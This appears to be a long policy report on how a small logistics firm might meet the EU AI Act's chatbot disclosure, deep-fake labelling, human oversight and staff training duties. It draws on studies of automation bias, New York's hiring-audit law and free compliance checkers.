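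A chatbot's provider must tell visitors that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly, allowing almost no doubt, and an ordinary customer helpdesk doesn't qualify. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the bot an "assistant" or announcing that "services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually sufficient, but bots that talk to children or give financial or health advice will probably have to repeat it. The bot must also disclose that it is AI when asked.

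Article 50 doesn't clearly cover a deployer who undermines the provider's AI disclosure, for instance by hiding the label and giving the bot an employee's name and photograph. Consumer law may apply instead, since it prohibits misleading customers about the main features of a service.

### When a small firm becomes the provider

The logistics company is only the deployer of a chatbot it uses as sold. It becomes a provider if it builds a chatbot or modifies a vendor's generative system, for example by training it on the company's old emails, and then puts the new system into service under its own name.

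Changing only the name of an ordinary chatbot probably doesn't make a company its provider, because the company has neither developed the system nor had it developed. The stricter rule that a new name alone makes a firm the provider applies to high-risk systems. If the company uploads its price list and delivery terms for the bot to consult, the vendor most likely remains the provider, since many business chatbots are designed to be used this way. This case is less clear, though, and the Commission doesn't discuss it.

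Firms will probably cross this line by accident more often now that an employee with a coding agent can build a chatbot in an afternoon, a job that used to take a software team. The extra duties are light for a simple bot. The company has to write a clear greeting, and it can rely on the underlying model's supplier for the machine-readable marks if those marks meet the legal standard. If they don't, the company is still responsible.

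### Which pictures need a label

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A picture of an invented driver next to an invented lorry can therefore be a deep fake, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

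Whether an advertising picture needs a label depends mainly on whether it misleads people about what the firm sells. A photograph of the company's real lorry on a generated Alpine road doesn't need one. A generated picture of twenty lorries outside the depot needs a label if the company owns only six, though the label wouldn't make the picture lawful if it broke the rules on misleading advertising. The Act has lighter rules for evidently creative or satirical works, but a generated customer praising the company's punctuality wouldn't qualify for them. A video of mice arguing about cheese, one of the Commission's own examples, isn't a deep fake. Pictures generated before 2 August 2026 don't need a label.

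The office manager could avoid these judgements by labelling every generated picture. Each label takes almost no work, but the company may not want to print "AI" throughout its brochure.

The provider's invisible mark doesn't replace the label, because people shouldn't need special software to find out that a picture is artificial. But the marks could help an authority find missing labels. It could crawl companies' websites, run the providers' detection tools on the pictures, and list those that have a mark but no visible label. Somebody would still have to check each one, because pictures that don't need a label, such as the mice, would have a mark too. The method would also miss pictures from generators with no working mark. But it would be much cheaper than visiting firms, and it would give the authority the list it needs to send warning letters.

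### The exception for text that a person has checked

AI-written text needs a label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public services or health. A post about the logistics company's climate-friendly deliveries may need one, because the Commission's exemption for advertising doesn't cover text that makes claims about matters like health, consumer safety or sustainability.

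Even then, the publisher needs no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after the review. The publisher should also make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

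This exception could easily become a formality. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), an organisation outside the media that signs the code and relies on the exception must have a policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review. It doesn't have to record individual reviews.

Suppose a municipality publishes ten AI-written notices a week. Checking them against the council's documents takes 15 minutes each, or two and a half hours a week, while skimming them all takes ten minutes. Either way, the municipality has the same policy and the same name on its website. Requiring a record of every review would burden small publishers, and some might just tick a box without checking the text. An authority can instead look for invented facts, or for an editor who supposedly checked forty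 long articles in an hour.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). The detector flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with a higher share at small local papers. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

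The other 95 might still have been legal in the EU, because an editor may have checked them properly. The detector doesn't measure whether that happened, and readers can't tell. But the study does suggest that small publishers seldom add a label voluntarily. In the EU, they will have a strong reason to claim the exception instead.

### What the code of practice offers

The code is a voluntary set of rules that the Commission has accepted as an adequate way to comply with the marking and labelling duties. Its most useful feature for a small firm is a free set of three icons, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" and "AI". The code explains where to put them, for example in the top right corner of a picture. A video needs the icon at the start and, where possible, at intervals, while an audio deep fake needs a spoken announcement.

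Signatories must also describe how they label content, make the relevant staff aware of the duty and correct mistakes that people report. These commitments depend on the organisation's size and resources, and formal training is only encouraged.

To sign the code, an organisation fills in a form and emails it to the European Commission. Authorities will then focus on whether it follows the code, and may count this in its favour when they set a fine. A firm that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and the Commission suggests that it compare them with the code's. For a firm that labels only a few pictures a year, the comparison could take longer than the labelling. Anyone may use the icons without signing, which is probably the sensible choice for most small firms.

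By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, 219 of them for the part on deployers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). About half of those that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. However, few of the small firms on the deployer list look like ordinary users of AI; one that does is a Spanish supplier of compressed air. Many of the entries are AI consultancies, marketing firms and software companies, and 14 are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media. Lufthansa, Iberdrola, Barcelona's provincial council and a few Greek news sites have also signed.

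Even if all 219 signatories were German, they would make up about one in 700 of Germany's estimated 150,000 deployers. Most of those deployers don't publish deep fakes, so the code hasn't necessarily failed because they haven't signed it. But the list doesn't show how well ordinary small firms are complying.

### What labels do to readers

In user tests of the EU icon in several member states, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. This is good evidence that the label can work as a notice, but not that it changes what people believe or do.

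*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 American and British participants. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

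Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies for their study *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They told some that an AI system had written the arguments, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the arguments were.

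These results may be compatible, because a headline gives readers little to go on except its source, whereas they can judge an argument for themselves. Both studies were online surveys about text, so they can't show what effect an icon on a haulier's brochure would have.

If a label makes accurate content look less reliable, as in the headline result, an honest small firm loses some credibility by using one, while a competitor that leaves it off loses nothing unless somebody notices. Cookie banners had the same problem, because sites that offered a fair reject button collected less data.

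### New York's test of a notice duty in hiring

New York City has required employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

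In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers about four months after the law took effect, spending up to half an hour per employer searching company websites and job platforms. Of 391 employers, they found 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had posted a notice, including 11 that had done both.

These figures can't be turned into a rate of violations, because an employer without a visible audit or notice might:

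- not use such a tool
- use one but not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking or waiting for an auditor
- have an audit but be keeping it private
- have sent the notice by email or post
- have put the documents where applicants can't easily find them

Some of these are violations and others are legal, but an outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't rule out emailed notices.

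The law's definition makes the problem worse, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties depending on how they describe their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

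The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is limited evidence about small firms. But these companies are more likely than a small haulier to have lawyers who know the law, so the low numbers are not encouraging for small firms.

Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that by September 2024 about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits through early November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of America's 500 largest companies.

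In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little proactive enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page by the vendor AI Audits USA. If that is right, a more careful check could have found many of the problems. The agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

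The law did change some decisions. Columbia News Service reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, and *Null Compliance* describes one company that said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Neither source measured whether the people who replaced the software chose more fairly, so we don't know whether applicants benefited.

### Will the EU have the same problem?

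The AI Act gives employers less room to argue that the law doesn't apply. Its notice duty covers high-risk systems even if they only help to make a decision, so the logistics company couldn't avoid the duty by saying that it gives the ranking less weight than the interview. European authorities can also demand documents, whereas Local Law 144 gave the city's agency no power to investigate proactively.

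But an outsider will still not be able to tell what a missing notice means. In the EU, one further reason is the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. If an applicant sees no notice in 2028, the company may have no ranking software, may be using an exempt product that went on the market in 2027, or may be ignoring its duty. The exemption covers only the high-risk duties, so it doesn't excuse a missing label on a deep fake.

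Private employers don't have to publish their notices or register their use of AI, so researchers can't repeat the New York study by searching websites. They would have to apply for jobs and then find out, probably from the software vendors, which employers used AI.

### The three notices at the logistics company

The three-level test looks like this for the company's chatbot, advertising pictures and hiring:

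| Notice | Presence | Function | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot greeting | The greeting mentions AI | Visitors notice and understand it before they type | A customer confirms an urgent delivery time with a person |
| Label on a deep fake | The icon is on the picture | People see it wherever the picture appears, including on a phone | A customer doesn't assume that the company owns twenty lorries |
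| Notice to applicants | The job advertisement mentions the software | Every applicant learns what the software does before it ranks them | A rejected driver asks for an explanation, and the company corrects a mistake |

Compliance will probably be best for the chatbot, because the vendor has to build in the notice, every customer of the vendor gets it, and anyone can check it by opening the chat. For most questions about deliveries, the notice will make little difference, because customers care more about whether the answer is right than about who wrote it.

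Most advertising pictures that need an AI label will probably lack one, at least at first. Staff at small companies may not realise that an AI-generated picture of a lorry that doesn't exist can count as a deep fake, or may not even have heard of the AI Act. Labels are easy to add, so warning letters could quickly make them more common.

The notice to applicants will probably be common where the hiring software inserts it automatically and rare where the employer has to remember to add it. Article 26(11) requires employers only to tell people that the system is being used on them. A more useful notice would also state which criteria the software applies, who makes the final decision and whom to ask about it. That takes three or four sentences, which the employer can combine with the privacy information it must already give applicants under the GDPR.

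The company could explain the software to its own staff at a team meeting before anyone applies for an internal post, and also tell staff representatives if there are any. A meeting may inform people better than an intranet notice, but the company should keep a dated note of it in case an inspector asks.

The company also should not reassure applicants that a person reviews every application unless someone does, because applicants who believe this have less reason to question a rejection.

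## Human oversight and staff training in a small firm

A person can review applications properly only if the software lets them disagree with its output and the company gives them time to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the company to appoint those people.

### From the vendor's design to the company's overseer

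Under Article 14, the vendor must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, and identify any others that the customer must carry out. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also lists the powers to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. The vendor describes all this in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the company to follow. If the instructions are as vague as "a qualified person should review the results", the logistics company's office manager won't know which results are most likely to be wrong.

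The company must find someone with competence, training, authority and support. Competence here means recognising a good dispatcher's CV, which the office manager may already be able to do. The training has to cover this particular software and its typical mistakes. Authority means that the manager can invite an applicant from the bottom of the list to interview without asking the owner. Support is mostly time, which is probably the first of the four that a busy firm will neglect.

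Unlike a data protection officer, the overseer doesn't have to be independent, so the manager who chose the software may also oversee it. This makes the duty feasible for a firm of 40, but a manager who finds serious faults in the software may have to admit that buying it was a mistake.

### One ranking, from score to rejection letter

Suppose 200 people apply for a job as a dispatcher. One of them ran a taxi control room for nine years, but the CV never mentions logistics, and the software ranks it 143rd. The office manager can intervene at several points:

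1. **The ranking appears.** The manager can disregard it for this vacancy, for example because many applicants sent scans that the software reads badly.
2. **The manager opens the list.** The top 20 are on the first page, but the manager can also look at the later pages.
3. **The manager reads a CV.** They can compare it with the job criteria and override the score.
4. **The manager picks people to interview.** They can include someone with a low score, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the scores.
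5. **The company sends the rejections.** If the software does this automatically, the manager can set a delay, because mistakes are much easier to correct before the letters go out.
6. **A rejected applicant asks for an explanation.** The company can still reverse its decision if the job is open.

The manager can also stop using the software altogether. That would be the right response if the software marked down career changers in general, because correcting one score would not fix the fault for the next vacancy.

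The taxi controller's chances depend mostly on the second step. If the manager never goes beyond the first page, an override button won't help.

### How often people catch AI errors

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to choose three of five candidates for a job, with about a minute for each qualified CV. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from white men and two from Asian, Black or Hispanic men. Without AI advice, participants favoured the white candidates about half the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI system recommended only the white candidates for well-paid jobs, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. With milder bias, closer to that of real systems, participants' choices largely matched the system's. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

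Following a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between equally good candidates, so none of these choices was clearly wrong by itself. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices, so an overseer who carefully reads one CV at a time could miss it. A small firm also has few decisions to add up and may not know its applicants' ethnic origin.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals mostly ignored AI advice. In the experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants. They followed even the strongest AI recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The HR staff had to pick people who would do well in an arithmetic test. With an AI system that took gender and nationality into account, they chose applicants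 who solved 59.9 sums on average, against 59.1 without AI. Following its advice every time would have raised the average to 64.8. The system's bias still affected participants' choices, making them less likely to choose Italians.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment is probably the better guide to CV software, because its participants shortlisted realistic CVs under time pressure. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, HR staff may reasonably have doubted that an applicant's age and income could predict arithmetic scores. But neither experiment studied people who had used the same tool for years, and only 12% of Gaudeul and colleagues' participants worked in firms with fewer than 50 staff.

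*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would notice errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors where the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something. This is a bad sign for hiring, where the overseer most needs to notice good applicants the software has missed.

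People are also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But even people who work hard can fail to check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they caught far more defects in some than in others.

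Human oversight works better when people know the work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment caught most of the AI system's mistakes and made gains in accuracy that people working without the system did not. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for it was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies paid online workers to do tasks they neither knew nor cared about. The office manager falls between the experts and the online workers, because they know the company's jobs but hire only a few people a year.

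*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied real recruiters, using data on 58,765 vacancies at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works. It measured fairness as a ratio, with 1 meaning that similarly qualified women and men were equally likely to be selected. The AI system's lists scored 0.699. Recruiters' review raised this to 0.791, close to the 0.813 of manual searches. The fairest lists came from recruiters who reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so part of the difference may come from the type of job. They also viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, far more than a haulier's office manager is likely to read.

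Having the manager judge a CV before seeing its score may improve oversight, and it costs almost nothing if the vendor lets customers hide the scores. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) combined ten datasets and found that people whose own first answer differed from incorrect AI advice rejected the advice 80% of the time. This method helps only when the person's first answer differs from the incorrect advice, which was uncommon. Improving the display may help less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

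### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when it fails. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

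Applicants seem to find human involvement reassuring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement affected their choices more than any procedural feature. A company can therefore gain trust by naming an overseer, even if that person does very little.

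Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight often fails and that bad arrangements make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and argue that this depends on the overseer's skills, the technology and the organisation, including the time it allows for oversight.

In the hiring example, several people share the work of oversight. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, with a tool that warns of poor sound in recorded interviews. A technician watches for problems across groups of applicants, and compliance officers decide whether reported problems are unfair. Errors may still go unnoticed in this example because there are many applicants and little time.

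The logistics company has the hiring manager but not the others. Green's objection therefore applies strongly to a firm that names its office manager as overseer and does nothing more. The objection is weaker if the firm tests whether the manager notices a planted mistake, but Article 26 doesn't explicitly require such a test.

### What ten hours of reading would catch

At three minutes per CV, the manager needs ten hours to read all 200 applications for the dispatcher job. If oversight means reading every CV, the software saves no time. Reading only the top 20 takes one hour and saves nine, but then nobody reads the other 180.

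The manager could instead read the top 20 and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the software has wrongly left nine suitable people, 5% of the other 180 applicants, out of the top 20. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the manager recognises 44% of these mistakes, the share the experts caught in *EduPanel*.

| Low-ranked CVs read | Extra time | Mistakes in the sample, on average | Chance of noticing at least one, for a perfect reader | Same chance, for a reader who notices 44% |
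|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 1 | 66% | 37% |
| 40 | 2 hours | 2 | 90% | 61% |
| 60 | 3 hours | 3 | 98% | 76% |
| 180 | 9 hours | 9 | 100% | over 99% |

Reading a sample of 40 would still save the company seven of the ten hours, but the sample would include only two of the nine mistakes on average. If the manager finds one, they need to read further, or the other suitable applicants will still be rejected. The sample has to be random, because reading ranks 21 to 60 would miss the taxi controller at 143.

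A sample without mistakes doesn't prove that the software is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule to decide when it is safe to stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level, a firm needs a number of error-free checks equal to 3 divided by that level. Forty such checks show only that the rate is probably below 7.5%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. A firm that checks ten low-ranked CVs for each of eight vacancies a year would need nearly four years to reach 300, and would have to start again if an update changed the rankings.

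Lijo also proposes comparing the time a tool saves with the extra errors it lets through. Skipping the 180 low-ranked CVs saves nine hours and misses nine suitable people, one for each hour. So if missing a suitable applicant costs the company less than an hour of the manager's time, about 40 euros, skipping the check saves the company money. It may well cost less, since the company needs one dispatcher and already has 20 candidates. For the taxi controller, the same mistake could mean missing out on a job. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore check less than applicants would want.

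Better software may not solve this problem. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer checks less as the tool improves, so the share of errors that get through stays the same until the tool is good enough to need no checking. A reviewer who overestimates the tool works faster and lets more errors through.

The nine hours may also be optimistic. In a survey of 424 British recruiters and employers by the job board CV-Library, most used AI to speed up hiring, but only 36% said it did, and 35% said AI tools made them miss strong candidates (Salivio, 2026, *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates*).

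### What logs and override rates reveal

The company can use the software's logs to check whether the manager had time to review the CVs. Reading 60 CVs at three minutes each takes three hours, so if the manager approved the shortlist nine minutes after the ranking appeared, nobody can have read them properly. A longer gap doesn't prove that anyone did, because the manager may have been doing something else. The company should also ask the vendor what the logs contain, because the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but doesn't specifically require hiring software to record which CVs a person opened.

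The override rate, the share of scores that the reviewer changes, is harder to interpret. It combines the errors the reviewer catches with the correct scores they change by mistake:

override rate = (share of wrong scores × share of those caught) + (share of correct scores × share of those changed)

| | Wrong scores | Caught | Correct scores changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewer | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
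| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Average tool, reviewer who matches *EduPanel*'s experts | 5% | 44% | 10% | 12% |

The good tool with an attentive reviewer and the poor tool with an inattentive one have the same override rate. The reviewer in the last row looks the most active, but four out of five of their changes make a correct score wrong. (In practice the experts often kept their own ratings even when they disagreed with the system, so real override rates may be lower.)

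A high override rate doesn't show that oversight is good. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they were right to reject the other 30%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to the results of a job test hired worse people on average. If an authority demanded a minimum override rate, firms could meet it by changing a few scores at random.

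To find out which row it is in, the company needs cases where it knows the right answer. It could plant a strong CV near the bottom of the list, or have a second person read a sample without seeing the scores.

### What training can add

TRAIBER.NRW recommends that firms meet the Act's training duties by giving basic awareness training to all staff who use AI functions, even automatic meeting minutes, and role-specific training where the use is high-risk.

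Basic training need not cost much. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) points to free courses, including an introduction to AI and one on the essentials of the Act. A small firm could ask its staff to take one, add half an hour on its own tools, and record who attended. Many firms have probably not done even this, since very few entrepreneurs in the Dutch Chamber of Commerce's 2025 survey were preparing for the Act.

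A general course probably won't make the manager much better at spotting bad rankings. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who knew about the use of AI in hiring followed biased advice as much as others did. Some participants first took a five-minute test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to tests used in workplace bias training. The test seemed to move their choices about 13 percentage points away from racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. They also took it just before the task, so the result is weak evidence of what people remember from a course months later.

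Training staff on the actual decision looks more promising. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for real oversight that include practice on cases the system is known to have got wrong and freedom to override it without a penalty for missing speed targets.

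The logistics company could do this with 20 old applications. The manager writes down a verdict on each one and then sees the software's scores, two of which a colleague has secretly changed. At three minutes per CV, this takes an hour. Unlike a course certificate, the exercise would show whether the manager notices mistakes, though it might not improve their judgement for long.

Regular practice may also keep the manager alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI system learned to handle it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua suggests that a worse tool can sometimes produce better results because people keep paying attention. Planting an occasional mistake might have a similar effect without making the software worse.

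### Chatbots that nobody approved

An overseer can't check a tool they don't know about. Suppose the head of dispatch finds the CV software slow and pastes the applications into a private chatbot account instead. The company then has no instructions for this use and no logs it controls, and may have become the provider of a high-risk system.

Private accounts also create a data protection problem. TRAIBER.NRW explains that chatbot companies may use what people enter into them to improve their models, unless the user opts out. The companies say they don't do this by default with business accounts, which also support the data processing contract that the GDPR requires.

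Paying for a business account would probably work better than banning unapproved tools, because it gives staff less reason to use their own, while a ban is hard to enforce when anyone can open a chatbot on their phone. The company could add half a page of rules saying which tool to use, whom to ask, and that nobody may use it to rank applicants. The owner could check whether the rules work through an anonymous survey asking staff which AI tools they used last month and what they put into them.

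## Who will do the work: vendors, advisers, public bodies and customers

An owner can choose a chatbot for the office and write half a page of rules without outside help. Most of the AI Act's other duties are harder for a firm with no lawyer or technician, so someone else will have to explain them, build them into the software, or check whether the firm has met them.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) extends the usual two-party view of regulation by adding an intermediary between the regulator and the target whose behaviour it wants to change. In the CV software case, the EU and the national authority are the regulator and the logistics company is the target. The software vendor, an adviser or a chamber of commerce can be the intermediary. The vendor is also a target, because the Act gives it duties of its own.

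Regulators rely on intermediaries for things they lack, such as access to firms, expertise, independence or the firms' trust. Abbott and colleagues expect them to do so most where a rule is vague or covers very different firms. The AI Act's duty to assign "competent" oversight is vague and covers organisations as different as hauliers, schools and clinics.

Intermediaries also have their own interests. If the target pays the intermediary, it can shop around for the most lenient one. Accredited private auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it caught fire in 2012. Inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it is cheaper, and they lobby for rules that documents can satisfy. A follow-up paper, *Enriching the RIT framework*, therefore treats the selection of intermediaries as an important problem in itself. Small firms rarely choose carefully and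 mostly use whoever is at hand. So for each candidate it matters whether it already reaches small firms, what it can do for them, who pays it, and how it tends to fail.

### Software vendors

When a small deployer buys its AI, the vendor is often the only outsider who knows that the firm uses the system. The vendor also designs the screen the office manager uses. For a high-risk system, Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, suitable input data and oversight measures, and, where relevant, how to collect the logs. The customer pays for the vendor's work through its subscription.

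Only the vendor has both the access and the expertise, but it isn't independent. Customers buy CV software to save time, much as many websites bought cookie banners to get consent. Suppose vendor A adds ten random low-ranked CVs to every shortlist, which take the manager 30 minutes per vacancy to review, and vendor B doesn't. B's product looks half an hour faster in a sales demonstration, and the buyer can't see the good applicants it misses.

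The law will correct this less than it appears to, because the exemption for systems already on the market also covers the vendor's duties under Articles 13 and 14. While a product is exempt, its defaults depend on what customers demand, and a firm with 40 staff has little influence over the vendor.

Larger customers have more bargaining power. A parcel carrier with 40,000 staff can refuse to sign until the vendor records which CVs a recruiter has opened. Once the vendor has built that feature, providing it to the logistics company as well costs very little. But the vendor may prefer to reserve it for an expensive plan, as Cookiebot did with its daily scans.

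### What makes a default a safeguard

The same feature can be a safeguard or a decoration, depending on how the vendor sets it up. These are examples for CV software:

| Feature | As a decoration | As a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | A sentence in the vendor's privacy policy | A text on the application form, which stays unless the employer removes it |
| Shortlist | The top 20 and an override button | The top 20 mixed with some random lower-ranked CVs, with scores hidden until the manager has judged them |
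| Confirmation of review | A box, ticked in advance, that says a person has reviewed the list | A warning if the manager is about to reject people whose CVs nobody has opened |
| Log | A record that the software made a ranking | A record of which CVs the manager opened and which scores they changed, in a form the customer can read |
| Instructions | A long PDF that recommends review by "a qualified person" | A short note beside the ranking on the mistakes the software makes most often |
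| Update | "Improvements and bug fixes" | A message that rankings may have changed, with a comparison on an old vacancy |

The safeguards work even if a manager never opens the settings, and skipping them takes some effort or leaves a trace. The features that are only for show produce the same evidence of compliance whether or not anyone looks at a CV. A pre-ticked box is worse than no box because it creates a false record that an inspector or a court might later believe.

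A busy manager can get around even a good default by opening ten CVs for two seconds each. The vendor can find out whether this happens much more easily than its customers can. Suppose it has 2,000 customers with eight vacancies a year each. With their agreement, it could add one invented but strong CV near the bottom of every list and reveal it before the manager sends any rejections. Even if the manager reads every invented CV, this takes each customer only 24 minutes a year, and the vendor gets 16,000 tests. It could also hide the scores for a randomly chosen half of its customers and see whether their managers notice more of the invented CVs. With this many tests, which no small firm could run alone, an improvement of a few percentage points would show up.

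Pooling would also help with small numbers. The logistics company would need nearly four years to complete 300 error-free checks, but a hundred employers could reach that total with three each. The employers would need to be hiring for similar jobs with similar criteria, since a ranking that works for drivers may fail for dispatchers.

A vendor has little reason to publish bad results from such tests, but an authority could ask for them. Spending 100 hours on each of 50 vendors would take 5,000 hours, less than half the time the Bundesnetzagentur might have for checking deployers, according to the earlier estimate. These checks would improve each product for all its customers, although they couldn't show how the manager in a particular office uses it.

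### Free compliance checkers

An owner who doesn't know whether the AI Act applies to them may well start with a free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 of these and studied 12. Companies run six of the 12, non-profits and academics run two each, and the European Commission and an individual run one each. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation.

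Some of the checkers are popular. One from a non-profit had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, though nobody knows how many of the visitors were small firms rather than lawyers or students. The checkers are free, but five require registration. Several providers also sell legal advice or governance software, so they gain more from a worried visitor than from one who learns that there is nothing to do.

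To test the eight questionnaires, the researchers described six imaginary cases, including a shop's chatbot, a spam filter and emotion recognition at work. They translated each case into answers to each questionnaire and collected the 48 reports that came out. They also recorded which articles of the Act each of the 12 checkers covered:

| Subject | Articles | Checkers that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
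| Prohibited practices and high-risk classification | 5 and 6 | 10 each |
| Transparency duties | 50 | 9 |
| AI literacy | 4 | 6 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight | 9 to 15 | 4 or 5 each |
| Deployer duties for high-risk systems | 26 | 5 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | 3 |

An employer can usually find out that its CV software is high-risk, but fewer than half of the checkers cover what the employer then has to do. This is because a few multiple-choice questions are enough to classify a system, but checking oversight requires knowing how the firm works.

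A cautious owner would probably trust the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* more than any other checker. Tao and colleagues rated it among the three best overall for features such as user guidance and data handling, but it covered neither Article 26 nor Article 27. It is still a beta version, and the law firm ZwillGen expects it to gain depth (*The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer*, 2025), so later versions may cover these articles.

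The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific writing. The rate was 83% for the Commission's checker and 92% for the Statworx AI Act Quick Check, whose reports averaged 46 words. Words such as "must", "should" and "need" appeared in 220 sentences, but 168 of these gave no instruction, and most of those 168 named a duty without explaining how to carry it out.

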